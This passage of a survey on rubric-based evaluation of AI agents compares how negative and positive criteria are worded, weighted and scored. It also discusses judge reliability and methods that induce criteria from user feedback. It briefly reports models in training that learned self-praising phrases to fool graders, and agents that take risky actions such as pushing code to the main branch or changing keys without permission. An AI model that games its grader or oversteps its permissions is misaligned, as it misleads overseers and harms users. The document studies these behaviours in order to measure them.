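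| Negative criterion | The agent issues a refund before it has established the order | The agent does not establish the order before it issues a refund |

If a log contains a refund, all four sentences are about the same fact. But a judge may misread the "not", and an agent that never issues a refund passes some versions more easily than others.

### Four designs and the reasons for them

SPUR and RUBICON keep positive and negative criteria in separate lists and subtract one total from the other. This suits their data because users' reasons for satisfaction are not simply the opposite of their reasons for dissatisfaction. For example, a customer may praise an unusually fast refund but not complain about one that takes the normal time. Each list has ten criteria, so neither counts for more just because it is longer.

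Each AutoLibra metric covers both good and bad behaviour and gets one verdict, so the judge can't penalise a reply both for being slow and for not being prompt. Zhu and colleagues leave "not applicable" verdicts out of the score because some metrics, such as one about search terms, apply only to some tasks.

HealthBench uses signed points. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding 0, and the judge decides whether the reply matches its description. The score for a conversation is

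score = points of all criteria met / points of all positive criteria.

A negative criterion that is met therefore lowers the numerator but doesn't change the denominator. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which scores research reports in the same way, explains that the denominator excludes negative criteria because an answer can earn at most zero points on them. A flawless answer thus scores exactly 1, and a bad one can score below 0.

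Later descriptions of HealthBench differ on how it handles scores below 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the benchmark averages the conversation scores and then limits the average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead limits each conversation's score before averaging. If two conversations score −0.60 and 0.80, the first rule gives 0.10 and the second gives 0.40. The first rule is probably the original, since *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as HealthBench's method. Under the second rule, a harmful reply can't score lower than an empty one.

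Signed points let experts record how serious a fault is. For *PRBench*, 182 finance and law professionals wrote tasks and 19,356 criteria with the same range of points. They first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. Akyürek and colleagues expected this order to make the weights more consistent.

The formula breaks down when every criterion is negative, because the bottom of the fraction is then 0. Rao and Callison-Burch handle this case separately in *Autorubric*:

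score = 1 − penalty points incurred / all penalty points.

If a list has only negative criteria, *Autorubric* starts the agent with full marks and subtracts points as the judge finds faults. It uses HealthBench's fraction when there is at least one positive criterion, and limits each result to between 0 and 1. Akyürek and colleagues also had to handle groups with only negative criteria when they scored categories separately, so they measured where a score falls between the lowest and highest possible totals.

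The fourth design allows only affirmative statements of good behaviour, which the judge marks as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Chen and colleagues use it in RuHarness, whose prompt forbids criteria of the form "the agent does not", "avoids" or "never". According to the prompt, a judge could mark a prohibition as satisfied when the agent did nothing, and a developer can learn from a prohibition what to remove from the agent's software but not what to add. For example, the prompt rejects a criterion that forbids more than three searches in a row without opening a document, and approves a version that requires the agent to open a result within three searches of starting a line of inquiry.

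Some prohibitions are awkward to rewrite as positive criteria. "The agent never reveals another customer's address" could become "the agent gives out only addresses from the customer's own account", but "only" still implies a negation, and the new wording no longer mentions the disclosure it is meant to prevent.

### How reliably judges handle negation

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) ran the test closest to customer service. They took 12 criteria for a helper in emotional-support dialogues, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice, and wrote each in four forms. The affirmative and negated forms had the same meaning, as did the form that began with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and the form that ended with an exception. Each form had a Korean and an English version. Six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google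 then judged 60 real dialogues, translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed cases.

The table shows how far judges from different companies agreed on the constructed cases in Korean, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Form of the criterion | English criteria | Korean criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Negated | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| With a condition | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| With an exception | 0.73 | 0.60 |

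In English, conditions and exceptions caused slightly more disagreement than negation did. Removing every "not" from a checklist would therefore leave some of the disagreement, and agent criteria contain many conditions ("after a failed call, the agent...").

Han and Kim also found that, across dialogues and constructed cases, the same judge gave contradictory verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms 12.1% of the time in English and 14.1% in Korean. At least one verdict in each pair must be wrong. Some of these contradictions are probably random variation, since the judges occasionally gave different verdicts on identical requests, though this was fairly rare for five of the six models.

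In one example of this error, the negated criterion, written in Korean, was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked it as violated and gave as its reason that the counsellor had summarised. That was true of the dialogue but meant the criterion was met, so someone who read only the explanation might not notice the mistake. The criterion is a double negative, which may be harder than a plain prohibition such as "the agent does not insult the customer".

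A stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was much more consistent. On the constructed cases, it contradicted itself between the affirmative and negated forms 3.5% of the time in Korean and never in English. It reasoned before answering, while the other models had reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so it is unclear whether size or reasoning made the difference. Two prompt changes helped the small models a little. Adding one satisfying and one violating example raised agreement on negated English criteria from 0.78 to 0.85, and asking for an explanation before the verdict raised agreement generally. No human labelled the cases, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Claude also drafted all the materials, which may have favoured the Claude judges.

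Tests in other settings gave similar results. *NegT2IBench* (2026) had models check whether pictures matched statements about what should and should not appear in them. Six judge models agreed with the reference answers less often when the negative statements were worded as negations. Their agreement fell by 7.8 to 18.8 points, and the two largest models lost 7.8 and 16.9. The researchers also asked about each element in both forms, which should always have reversed the answer. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer for 77.5% of elements, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 40.7%.

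In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria without changing the replies. Their judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of pairs of original and reversed criteria for replies from one model, and 32.2% for replies from another. These rates are very low, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model. Some unchanged verdicts may also have been right, since a reply that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin".

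Negative criteria can confuse a judge even when they don't contain "not", because "met" then means that the agent did something wrong. Several judge prompts explain this at length. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, tells its judge in three different ways that "met" on a negative criterion means the fault occurred. It also warns that such a criterion may mention what a good answer would contain, but only as background. For example, a judge scoring "The agent issues a refund without confirming the order" might see the word "confirming" and look for a confirmation. Rao and Callison-Burch label each criterion as positive or negative but tell the judge that its job in both cases is to decide whether the behaviour is there. Their prompt adds that an answer which mentions a mistake only to warn against it has not made the mistake.

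Given this evidence, the safest wording for a prohibition is usually a plain description of the fault, such as "the agent issues a refund before it has established the order". The judge only has to decide whether this happened, and the scoring formula subtracts points if it did.

### Why lists lean towards successes or failures

Criteria written from a task tend to be positive because a task describes what someone wants. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, observed this in rubrics used to train language models. In one of their examples, a rubric about a test for carbon dioxide awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer that says this and then adds irrelevant chemistry gets full marks. They also cite an earlier finding that models in training learned to praise themselves with phrases like "the following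 advice is the most relevant", which few people would think to forbid in advance and which often fooled the grader.

OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. The model in training and a control model answer the same prompt. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous training step. A separate model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, which join the human-written ones for that training step. The grader scores the answers on the combined list, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

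Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training direction ≤ K × total weight of the missing criteria,

where K does not depend on the rubric and negative weights count by their size. Adding missing criteria lowers this ceiling. But the argument assumes that the new criteria are among the true ones, and a criterion that no user cares about would not help.

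The table compares the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three trained versions of it. In the last column, the control was the model from the previous step. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With criteria from single answers added | OnlineRubrics |
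|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics did best on all four measures, and comparing two answers worked better than examining one at a time. On AlpacaEval, however, OnlineRubrics' 8.6-point gain over human-written rubrics shrinks to 2.4 points after adjustment for length. The human-written rubrics had raised the unadjusted score by 16.4 points but did not raise the adjusted score. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from longer answers, as expected from rubrics that reward adding things and rarely penalise excess.

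OnlineRubrics doesn't fully correct the bias toward positive criteria either. Its prompt asks for positive weights only, so a criterion about a new fault rewards responses for avoiding it. An empty answer would satisfy one such criterion, "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

Lists derived from failures tend to use negative criteria. All 13 items about the agent's own behaviour in Critic Rubrics describe faults, and a run can avoid every one without producing anything useful. RuHarness also starts from failures, but its prompt requests the action that would have worked. Whether criteria are positive or negative thus depends partly on their source and partly on a choice of wording.

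### Three logs under different scoring rules

Three invented logs show an agent that changes bookings for customers. In log X, the agent resolves the request politely but also makes a change the customer never authorised. In log Y, it is curt and repeats a failed tool call, but resolves the request properly. In log Z, it never replies.

| Criterion | Points | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent resolves the request | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
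| The agent confirms the details | +3 | No | Yes | No |
| The agent is courteous | +1 | Yes | No | No |
| The agent makes an unauthorised change | −8 | Present | Absent | Absent |
| The agent repeats a failed call unchanged | −2 | Not applicable | Present | Not applicable |

The next table scores the same verdicts using different arithmetic. Where the scoring uses points, "not applicable" counts as the absence of the fault.

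| Scoring rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives met minus negatives present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Points, divided by the maximum of 9 | −0.22 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The same, with scores below 0 raised to 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Position between the lowest total (−10) and the highest (9) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Share of applicable criteria passed | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Share passed, counting "not applicable" as a pass | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
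| Negative criteria only, starting from 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most people would put Y first by a wide margin. Simple subtraction ties Y with X because it weighs courtesy and the unauthorised change equally. The share of applicable criteria passed puts Y only slightly ahead, and that lead disappears if X gets credit on the failed-call criterion when no call failed. Signed points clearly separate Y from X. They also rank X below Z, as would a company that minds unauthorised changes more than silence, but X and Z tie if negative scores are raised to 0.

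### Grave failures, idle agents and double counting

Equal weights let trivial successes make up for a serious failure. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer outscores "Paris" because it has a heading and a friendly closing. To prevent this, *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, gives its criteria very different weights. When every criterion applies, the accuracy of the final calculation counts for 10.36% of the total and the correct file extension for 0.08%.

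A large penalty may not lower a score enough if the positive criteria are worth many more points. Rezaei and colleagues print a chemistry rubric that has 14 positive criteria worth 51 points in total and deducts 10 points for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule. An otherwise perfect answer that made this mistake would still score 41/51, or 0.80. In *PRBench*, penalties of 8 to 10 points are meant for errors that make an answer fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical, but its long lists can dilute these penalties in the same way. If the booking company added 40 points of formatting criteria and log X met them all, log X's score would rise from −0.22 to 0.78.

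When no amount of good work should excuse an action, a rule separate from the summed score is safer. Claw-Eval, for example, gives a zero for any forbidden action. Someone still has to decide which failures should trigger such a rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how examiners and models grade legal answers, reports that examiners disagree about whether to fix the penalty for grave errors in advance or leave it to the grader.

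The agent in log Z does nothing, but it gets full marks on the negative criteria alone and beats X on the scale from the lowest possible total to the highest. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) codes each pitfall as 1 when the answer avoids it and 0 when it doesn't. A higher value is then better on every criterion, which is convenient for a statistical model, but an empty answer gets a point for every pitfall. The simplest remedy is to award nothing for the absence of a fault, as HealthBench does. A list that does award points for it needs at least one heavily weighted criterion for finishing the task.

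A rubric also needs a rule for criteria that don't apply. *MBABench-2.0* drops them and divides their weight among the others in the same category, so each category still counts for a fixed part of the score. Without such a rule, error handling would count for less and tone for more in a log with no failed calls. *Autorubric* offers four ways to treat a criterion the judge can't assess: leave it out (the default), give it zero, give it partial credit or treat it as failed.

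The last problem is double counting. Suppose the booking company's list already awards 3 points for confirming the details of a change to a booking, and the company adds "the agent changes a booking without confirming the details", worth −3. Log X's score would fall from −0.22 to −0.56, even though the new criterion adds no information about the agent. Keeping positive and negative criteria in separate lists makes such pairs more likely, because "gives clear answers" can be added to one list and "gives confusing answers" to the other without anyone comparing them. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts not to penalise the same mistake twice.

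A single criterion with several outcomes can replace a pair of positive and negative criteria. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full credit for most criteria when they are met, half when they are partly met, none when the answer omits the point and minus half when it gets the point wrong. For "the agent states the amount of the refund", the right amount would earn 1, omitting it 0 and a wrong amount −0.5. The judge has a harder choice than yes or no, but the list needs only one criterion, and an agent scores higher for omitting the amount than for getting it wrong.

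A single mistake can also cause an agent to fail several criteria that are not opposites. An agent that picks the wrong order will then refund the wrong amount and report the wrong amount to the customer. According to *SoK*, legal examiners don't count follow-on errors twice, and may judge a later step by whether it follows from the student's own earlier decision. A grader applying this rule to the refund agent would deduct points for choosing the wrong order but accept the report if it matched the refund the agent actually made.

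## Which criteria the methods recover for task success, tool use, error handling and tone

A company could word and score every criterion well and still choose the wrong criteria. Nineteen of the 20 criteria in SPUR's list for Bing Copilot begin with "The user", and none of the 20 mentions a tool call. By contrast, most of the features in Critic Rubrics describe faults in the agent's own work. The induced lists differ in this way on task success, tool use, error handling and tone.

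### Task success

AutoLibra derived several metrics about reaching the goal from reviewers' comments. One metric on Sotopia is "Goal Achievement & Outcome Effectiveness", which the judge marked −1 in 19% of runs. Comments from CoGym's users led to "Instruction Adherence & Follow-Through", which had a failure rate of 24%.

For the puzzle game Baba-Is-AI, the metrics break success into steps. After the last revision of the prompt, the agent scored 87.5% on "Win Condition Recognition" and 5.3% on "Win Rule Construction". It usually identified what would win a level but rarely built the winning rule, which some levels require. A developer could not have learned this from the 55% success rate.

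Critic Rubrics, which Wang and colleagues built for coding agents, has four features in this family: the agent misunderstood the goal, ignored an explicit instruction, added something nobody had asked for ("scope creep"), or delivered "incomplete or nonfunctional code". Ignored instructions were the most common fault of all, at 40.1% of the segments used to test the critic. Scope creep occurred in 21.9% and incomplete work in 13.6%. (The counts behind these shares imply about 3,550 segments, while the paper gives 1,547 from real use, so the shares may include benchmark runs.)

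SPUR's criteria describe task success in terms of the user's experience. Its list for MWOZ, the booking dataset, includes receiving the requested phone number or price, going through several failed bookings, and having to compromise on a preference. The Bing list has a negative criterion for conversations that end abruptly with the request unfulfilled, and a positive one for users who request tasks within the system's abilities. Nearly every refund conversation would meet the positive criterion, so it would do little to distinguish one refund conversation from another.

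RUBICON's criteria are more specific to the task. They include whether the assistant showed where in the code the error occurred and whether it supplied a code snippet. Biyani and colleagues contrast these with generic criteria from SPUR, such as "helps the user". They illustrate six criteria with one good and one bad conversation. Both conversations got the same verdict on "the user cooperates and provides the necessary information when asked". In the good one, the user never sent the code the assistant asked for, but the assistant still solved the problem.

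### Tool use

Critic Rubrics is the most useful source on tool use. Its "improper tool use" feature covers wrong commands, unsuitable tools and missing dependencies. Other features cover writing files to the wrong place, failing to read existing code before starting, and taking risky steps without permission, such as pushing code to a project's main branch or changing passwords and keys. The labelling model's instructions allow an agent to delete files it created itself. An expert who wrote "the agent never deletes a file without permission" might not think of that exception until the criterion had flagged many harmless deletions.

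The feature "insufficient clarification" means that the agent acted on an ambiguous request, as the refund agent did in conversation A when it picked the lamp. o3 found this fault in 4.1% of the segments mentioned above. In the effect analysis, it appeared in 1,000 labelled segments from real use but in only 14 benchmark runs. Benchmark tasks are usually unambiguous, so a method that learned only from benchmark runs would be unlikely to find this criterion.

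AutoLibra's tool metrics concern whether the agent found the right thing. It produced "Search and Retrieval Accuracy" (13% failures) and "Data Analysis Competence" (2%) for CoGym, and "Query and Search Strategy Efficiency" (7%) for WebVoyager. None of the metrics for CoGym, Sotopia or WebVoyager deals directly with permission, though CoGym's "Autonomy and Proactiveness" (28%) is the closest. Zhu and colleagues quote a complaint that an agent had "too much autonomy to decide what to do on its own", but the metric's name doesn't show whether more autonomy is better or worse.

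SPUR's Bing and booking lists have no criteria for how the agent used its tools. A failed booking counts because the user experienced it, regardless of which tool call caused it.

### Error handling

WebVoyager put 44% of failures into one category, "navigation stuck". AutoLibra produced four metrics covering the same failures: error recovery (15%), step efficiency (13%), navigation accuracy (11%) and the handling of access barriers (2%). The split is useful because the remedies differ. An agent that keeps clicking a button that doesn't work needs a rule about changing its approach, while an agent that reaches a login page may need a password or a different site.

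The four rates add up to 41%, which is probably close to the experts' 44% only by coincidence. The experts' categories for WebVoyager add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of failed runs, with one reason assigned to each run. Each AutoLibra rate is the share of runs that received a −1 verdict on that metric, and one run can count under several metrics.

Critic Rubrics defines "loop behavior" as repeating the same failed action at least three times, which o3 found in 3.0% of segments. o3 also found weak debugging (ignoring an observed failure) in 13.3% and insufficient testing (skipping reasonable tests) in 24.2%. An agent that skips tests may never discover its mistakes. The small critic model reproduced o3's labels very well for looping (an AUC of 0.94) and much less well for improper tool use (0.66), perhaps because a threshold of three repetitions is less open to interpretation.

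Critic Rubrics also separates outside failures, such as a provider outage, from those the agent caused, such as being unable to start a server because it left an earlier one running on the same port. A refund service could use the same distinction to avoid blaming its agent when the payment system is down.

The error-handling criteria in SPUR's Bing list are about politeness. The list penalises the agent if it neither acknowledges nor apologises for a mistake the user points out, but counts a user's polite, cooperative correction as a sign of satisfaction. The reply "Thanks, but I meant the kettle" could therefore count in the agent's favour twice, for the thanks and for the polite correction. Critic Rubrics would label the same reply as a clarification, since its instructions give "I meant X, not Y" as an example.

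### Tone

Most of SPUR's criteria about tone describe how the user sounds. The Bing list has thanks, enthusiastic words or emoticons, and a lack of frustration among its positive criteria, and anger and disappointment among its negative ones. The booking list adds a polite farewell. All 20 Bing criteria had significantly different average scores in liked and disliked conversations, so they reflect satisfaction. But a developer can't tell from the user's tone what the agent did to cause it.

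*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the agent's side of the conversation. The researchers work on a voice assistant at Amap, Alibaba's map service, and wanted to measure how human a reply sounds. Three experts rated replies as 0 (fatally flawed), 1 (poor) or 2 (good). The learning set contained 50 conversations with four replies each, and the experts agreed on the ratings of all 200 replies.

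The researchers ran Inverse Constitutional AI on this material as a baseline, and it produced eight criteria. Five concern manner, such as avoiding "emotional language and exclamation marks" and avoiding dramatic or poetic language. Two of these are nearly the same, since both reward care or validation that isn't "performative". The other three concern making things up, and reward replies that don't invent context, assume too much about the user or tell "fake autobiographical stories". None of the eight covers tool use, recovering from errors or the length of a reply.

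GrowLoop's own method has a model draft a rubric from the ratings, compare a judge's scores with the experts', find the cause of recurring disagreements and revise the rubric. The model also receives rubric designs from existing benchmarks, so the result isn't purely induced. It has two parts. The judge first checks six standards, and any violation gives the reply a 0. The three published standards are about misunderstanding what the user wants, endorsing harm, and inventing personal experiences or abilities. Replies that pass go on to 18 quality criteria, each scored from 1 to 5 and combined as

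quality = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight,

over the criteria that apply. A result of 3.9 or more becomes a 2, and anything lower becomes a 1. Suppose a reply scores 4 for length (weight 0.17), 3 for warmth (0.07) and 4 for sounding like speech (0.07), and nothing else applies. The result is 1.17/0.31, or 3.77, so the reply gets a 1. With a 4 for warmth, it would get a 2.

Some rules override this arithmetic. A formal linking word such as "furthermore" caps the natural speech score at 3, and a 3 on that criterion caps the whole reply at 1. Game pacing has a weight of only 0.01, but praising the user in the middle of a word game also caps the whole reply at 1. The weights are a poor guide to what matters in this rubric. Amap has published only five of the 18 quality criteria in full and keeps the rest private.

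In one revision, the method made the criterion about length more precise. A user had repeatedly turned the assistant away, and it replied that it would stop talking and keep them company quietly. The experts gave this reply a 1, but the judge gave it a 2. The method traced the error to the length criterion, which had the judge check whether the content was relevant, and changed it so that the judge checks whether the user requested the content. The judge then agreed with the experts on that reply and on a similar one that the researchers wrote as a check.

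The finished rubric agreed with the experts on 86.0% of the 200 learning replies with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, and on 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. The more useful test used 178 other conversations. The experts were unanimous on only 364 of the 712 replies, which gave 355 pairs for comparison. In the table's first column of figures, a method must give the right verdict, including ties. The second column covers only pairs where the experts preferred one reply, and a method gets half credit for calling a tie.

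| Method | Exact verdict | Experts' preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| GrowLoop | 78% | 87% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 58% | 85% |
| Auto-Rubric (tested as OpenJudge) | 58% | 70% |
| General judging prompt from Arena-Hard | 27% | 43% |
| General judging prompt from MT-Bench | 23% | 38% |

When the experts had a preference, the eight short criteria matched it almost as often as GrowLoop's much longer rubric did, so most of GrowLoop's lead over them probably comes from how it handles ties. The test also favoured GrowLoop, because it had generated the conversations, using its rubric to decide what they should test. The two hand-written prompts were made for general question answering, where a fuller answer is often better. Nobody wrote a checklist for this voice assistant, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an expert's checklist would have done.

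### AutoLibra's metrics beside the experts' categories

For three environments, Zhu and colleagues paired AutoLibra's metrics with categories that the environments' creators had defined. Each metric's figure is its share of −1 verdicts. The figures for the creators' categories are failure rates or scores from the original papers.

| Environment | Experts' category | Matching AutoLibra metrics |
|---|---|---|
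| CoGym | Communication (65%) | Responsiveness (75%); communication clarity (8%) |
| CoGym | Situational awareness (40%) | Instruction adherence (24%) |
| CoGym | Planning (39%) | Refinement and adaptability (47%); autonomy (28%) |
| CoGym | Environmental awareness (28%) | Content quality (16%); search accuracy (13%); data analysis (2%) |
| CoGym | Personalization (16%) | Interface and user experience (23%) |
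| Sotopia | Goal completion (14%) | Goal achievement (19%) |
| Sotopia | Believability (4%) | Naturalness (5%); consistent personality (2%); use of identity (1%) |
| WebVoyager | Navigation stuck (44%) | Error recovery (15%); step efficiency (13%); navigation accuracy (11%); access barriers (2%) |
| WebVoyager | Hallucination (22%) | Information accuracy (16%) |
| WebVoyager | Prompt misalignment (9%) | Relevance of results (9%) |

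AutoLibra found a counterpart for all five CoGym categories, but some of the matches are loose. A clumsy interface isn't obviously a failure of personalization, and an agent can ignore an instruction while being aware of the situation. Zhu and colleagues say that the failure rates roughly agree with CoGym's. They do for environmental awareness, where the three metrics add up to 31% if no run failed more than one of them, but not for situational awareness, where the rates are 24% and 40%.

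The names also show what users noticed. The experts' "communication" could mean many things, but the users' comments were mostly about responsiveness, which had a failure rate of 75%, compared with 8% for unclear communication. The company could respond by making the agent faster or having it report its progress.

Some metrics had no counterpart among the experts' categories. For Sotopia, the text of the paper says there were four, but its table lists only three: negotiation tactics (14%), flexibility in dialogue (7%), and responding and ending conversations properly (5%). For WebVoyager, the new metrics were search strategy (7%) and the quality of the final output (18%). (Several expert categories also had no matching metric, including most of Sotopia's.)

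Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts could not have designed such fine-grained metrics, which seems too strong. WebVoyager's analysis was meant to explain why runs failed, and a run can reach its goal and still end with a poor summary. Experts who set out to judge the quality of the output might well have thought to assess the summary.

### Which faults go with failure

Wang and colleagues measured how each feature in Critic Rubrics relates to success. For a feature such as looping, the effect is

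Δ = success rate when the feature is present − success rate when it is absent.

SWE-bench and SWE-Gym are collections of coding tasks with tests. The real-use data relies on what happened to the agent's code afterwards. The table gives Δ in percentage points, and an asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Fault | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
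|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the goal | −25* | −16* | −5* |
| Incomplete implementation | −21* | −21* | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21* | −14* | −1 |
| Looping | −20* | −19* | +6* |
| Insufficient debugging | −18* | −15* | +2 |
| Insufficient analysis | −15* | −15* | −4* |
| Improper tool use | −7 | 0 | +1 |
| Ignored an instruction | −4 | −6* | −1 |
| Scope creep | −2 | −5* | +4* |
| File management errors | −2 | −3 | +6* |
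| Risky action without permission | +19 | 0 | +5* |

(The +19 comes from only 16 runs.)

The paper summarises the main benchmark effects as 15 to 21 points, although its table includes one of 14 and one of 25. The links between faults and failure are much weaker in real use. Wang and colleagues write that the same faults generally still go with failure there, but the link reverses for three of the first six faults in the table.

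Among the users' replies, requests to undo the work (−13) remain the clearest sign of failure. Requests to commit or publish the code went with slightly more success (+3), and expressions of frustration had no measurable association with success (+1). A list of users' moods might therefore predict thumbs ratings quite well but be of little use for judging whether the code was good.

Difficult tasks could produce both the faults and the failures, so none of these figures shows that a fault causes failure. Suppose a refund agent handles 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones. It succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not it checks its work. It skips the check on 10 easy requests and 50 hard ones. Its success rate is then 48% when it skips the check and 72% when it doesn't, even though making it check every time would not raise its overall success rate.

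Some features also overlap with the outcome by definition. Code that doesn't work will usually fail its tests, so "incomplete implementation" nearly means failure. A request to undo the work can directly cause the code to be removed.

The positive figures have plausible explanations too. An agent that pushes code to the main branch without permission may get more of its code into the project, which would make a risky action look successful. Missing cases could weaken the other links, because an agent that looped for an hour and never committed anything has no survival label and is left out of that comparison. The loops that remain are mostly ones the agent or the user got past.

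"Insufficient clarification" had an effect of −1 point in real use, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a method that selected criteria by their link with outcomes would probably discard it. A customer whose money went to the wrong order would still want that criterion included.

### How the signal shapes the list

Thumb ratings mostly produce criteria about users' reactions, test results produce criteria about work habits, and written comments produce a mixture. This makes sense, because a user who clicks a thumb has seen the agent's messages but perhaps not its tool calls, and the text around the click contains the user's thanks or complaints. Passing a test depends on what the agent did, so RuHarness's criteria concern topics such as scripts and error messages. A person who writes a comment can mention anything they noticed.

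The topics of the comments also depend on who writes them. CoGym's users complained about waiting and the interface, while the researchers who reviewed web agents wrote about searches, navigation and wasted steps.

The criteria also depend on the prompts and the method, not only on the signal. SPUR's prompts direct GPT-4 to the user's own words, which would favour criteria about users' reactions whatever the labels were. RUBICON's domain instructions help explain its criteria about code snippets and the location of errors. In the GrowLoop study, three methods used the same expert ratings. One produced eight criteria about manner and invention, another produced five broad themes that include correct arithmetic, and GrowLoop produced its 18 criteria and six standards. No study has yet applied one method to the same agent logs with thumbs, test results and comments in turn, which would show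 how much each signal contributes.

The last table gives typical criteria from each list, in shortened form. "None" means that no published criterion clearly belongs to the family.

| Method and signal | Task success | Tool use | Error handling | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR (thumbs or satisfaction labels) | User gets the requested information | None | User points out an error and gets no apology | User thanks the agent |
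| RUBICON (good and bad labels) | Assistant supplies a code snippet | None | Assistant repeats the same diagnostic steps | User expresses gratitude |
| Inverse Constitutional AI (expert ratings, in GrowLoop) | None | None | None | Reply avoids exclamation marks |
| GrowLoop (expert ratings) | Reply misunderstands what the user wants | None | Agent accepts criticism | Reply sounds like speech and is no longer than requested |
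| AutoLibra (comments) | Agent achieves the goal and follows instructions | Agent searches accurately | Agent recovers from errors and handles access barriers | Agent converses naturally |
| Critic Rubrics (real use and benchmark runs, with expert editing) | Agent delivers incomplete work | Agent misuses a tool or takes a risky step without permission | Agent loops or ignores a failure | User expresses frustration |
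| RuHarness (test results) | Output file exists under the right name | Agent runs the scripts it wrote | Agent reads error messages | None |

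## How well the two kinds of list judge

A fair comparison of induced and hand-written lists requires the same judge to apply both to the same conversations. Few researchers have done this with agent conversations. In the closest test, on a debugging assistant, the two kinds of list tied on accuracy. In a much larger test, on single answers, the hand-written lists did far better.

### A tie on 50 debugging conversations

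Biyani and colleagues tested four lists on 50 held-out debugging conversations. Two were generated from the other 50 conversations, one by RUBICON and one by SPUR. The third was SPUR's published list for Bing Copilot. An engineer who worked on the debugging assistant made the fourth from the Bing list by replacing the criteria that didn't suit the assistant, three of the ten positive and four of the ten negative.

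The paper gives percentages, which can be converted to counts because the test set had 25 good and 25 bad conversations. As before, separation is the gap between the two groups' average scores, and yield is the share of conversations that can be labeled from their scores with at least 90% precision.

| List | Good conversations passed | Bad conversations passed | Accuracy | Separation | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
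| RUBICON | 24 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 76% | 27.4 | 84% |
| Bing list, edited by the engineer | 22 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 76% | 11.3 | 64% |
| Bing list, unedited | 22 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 70% | 11.0 | 58% |
| SPUR | 19 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 58% | 3.0 | 28% |

The judge got 38 of the 50 conversations right with both RUBICON's list and the edited one. The margin of error on each figure is about 12 percentage points either way, so the test was too small to detect a modest difference. The judge passed 11 bad conversations with RUBICON's list and nine with the edited one, more than a third of the bad conversations in both cases. A difference of two conversations is a poor basis for choosing a list, even for a company that mainly wants to catch failures.

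RUBICON's clearest advantage is that its scores gave confident labels for 42 conversations, compared with 32 for the edited list. That would leave people 8 conversations to read instead of 18. The real difference is probably smaller, because the researchers seem to have used the test labels to find the score ranges that counted as confident.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that RUBICON's criteria outperform "rubrics manually written by experts". However, nobody wrote a list for the assistant from scratch. The test compared RUBICON's list with another induced list that had some hand-written replacements. SPUR had produced 13 of the 20 criteria on the edited list, and a single engineer chose the replacements by intuition. The replacements still seem to have helped, since the judge passed three fewer bad conversations with the edited list than with the original Bing list, and just as many good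 ones.

### The rating scale mattered more than the criteria

RUBICON's separation was nine times that of SPUR and about two and a half times that of the Bing lists. The paper's introduction gives the ninefold figure for all three alternatives, but it is correct only for SPUR.

Much of RUBICON's lead over SPUR also came from how the judge gave its ratings. In the main comparison, it rated SPUR's criteria with numbers but RUBICON's on the five-point agreement scale. Biyani and colleagues had found that models are usually inconsistent when giving numerical ratings, so the team rescored SPUR's criteria on the agreement scale. They first used a general prompt, then one that described the debugging assistant's job and what a good conversation looks like.

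| How the judge rated SPUR's criteria | Good conversations passed | Bad conversations passed | Accuracy | Separation | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 19 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 58% | 3.0 | 28% |
| Agreement scale | 19 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 70% | 14.5 | 48% |
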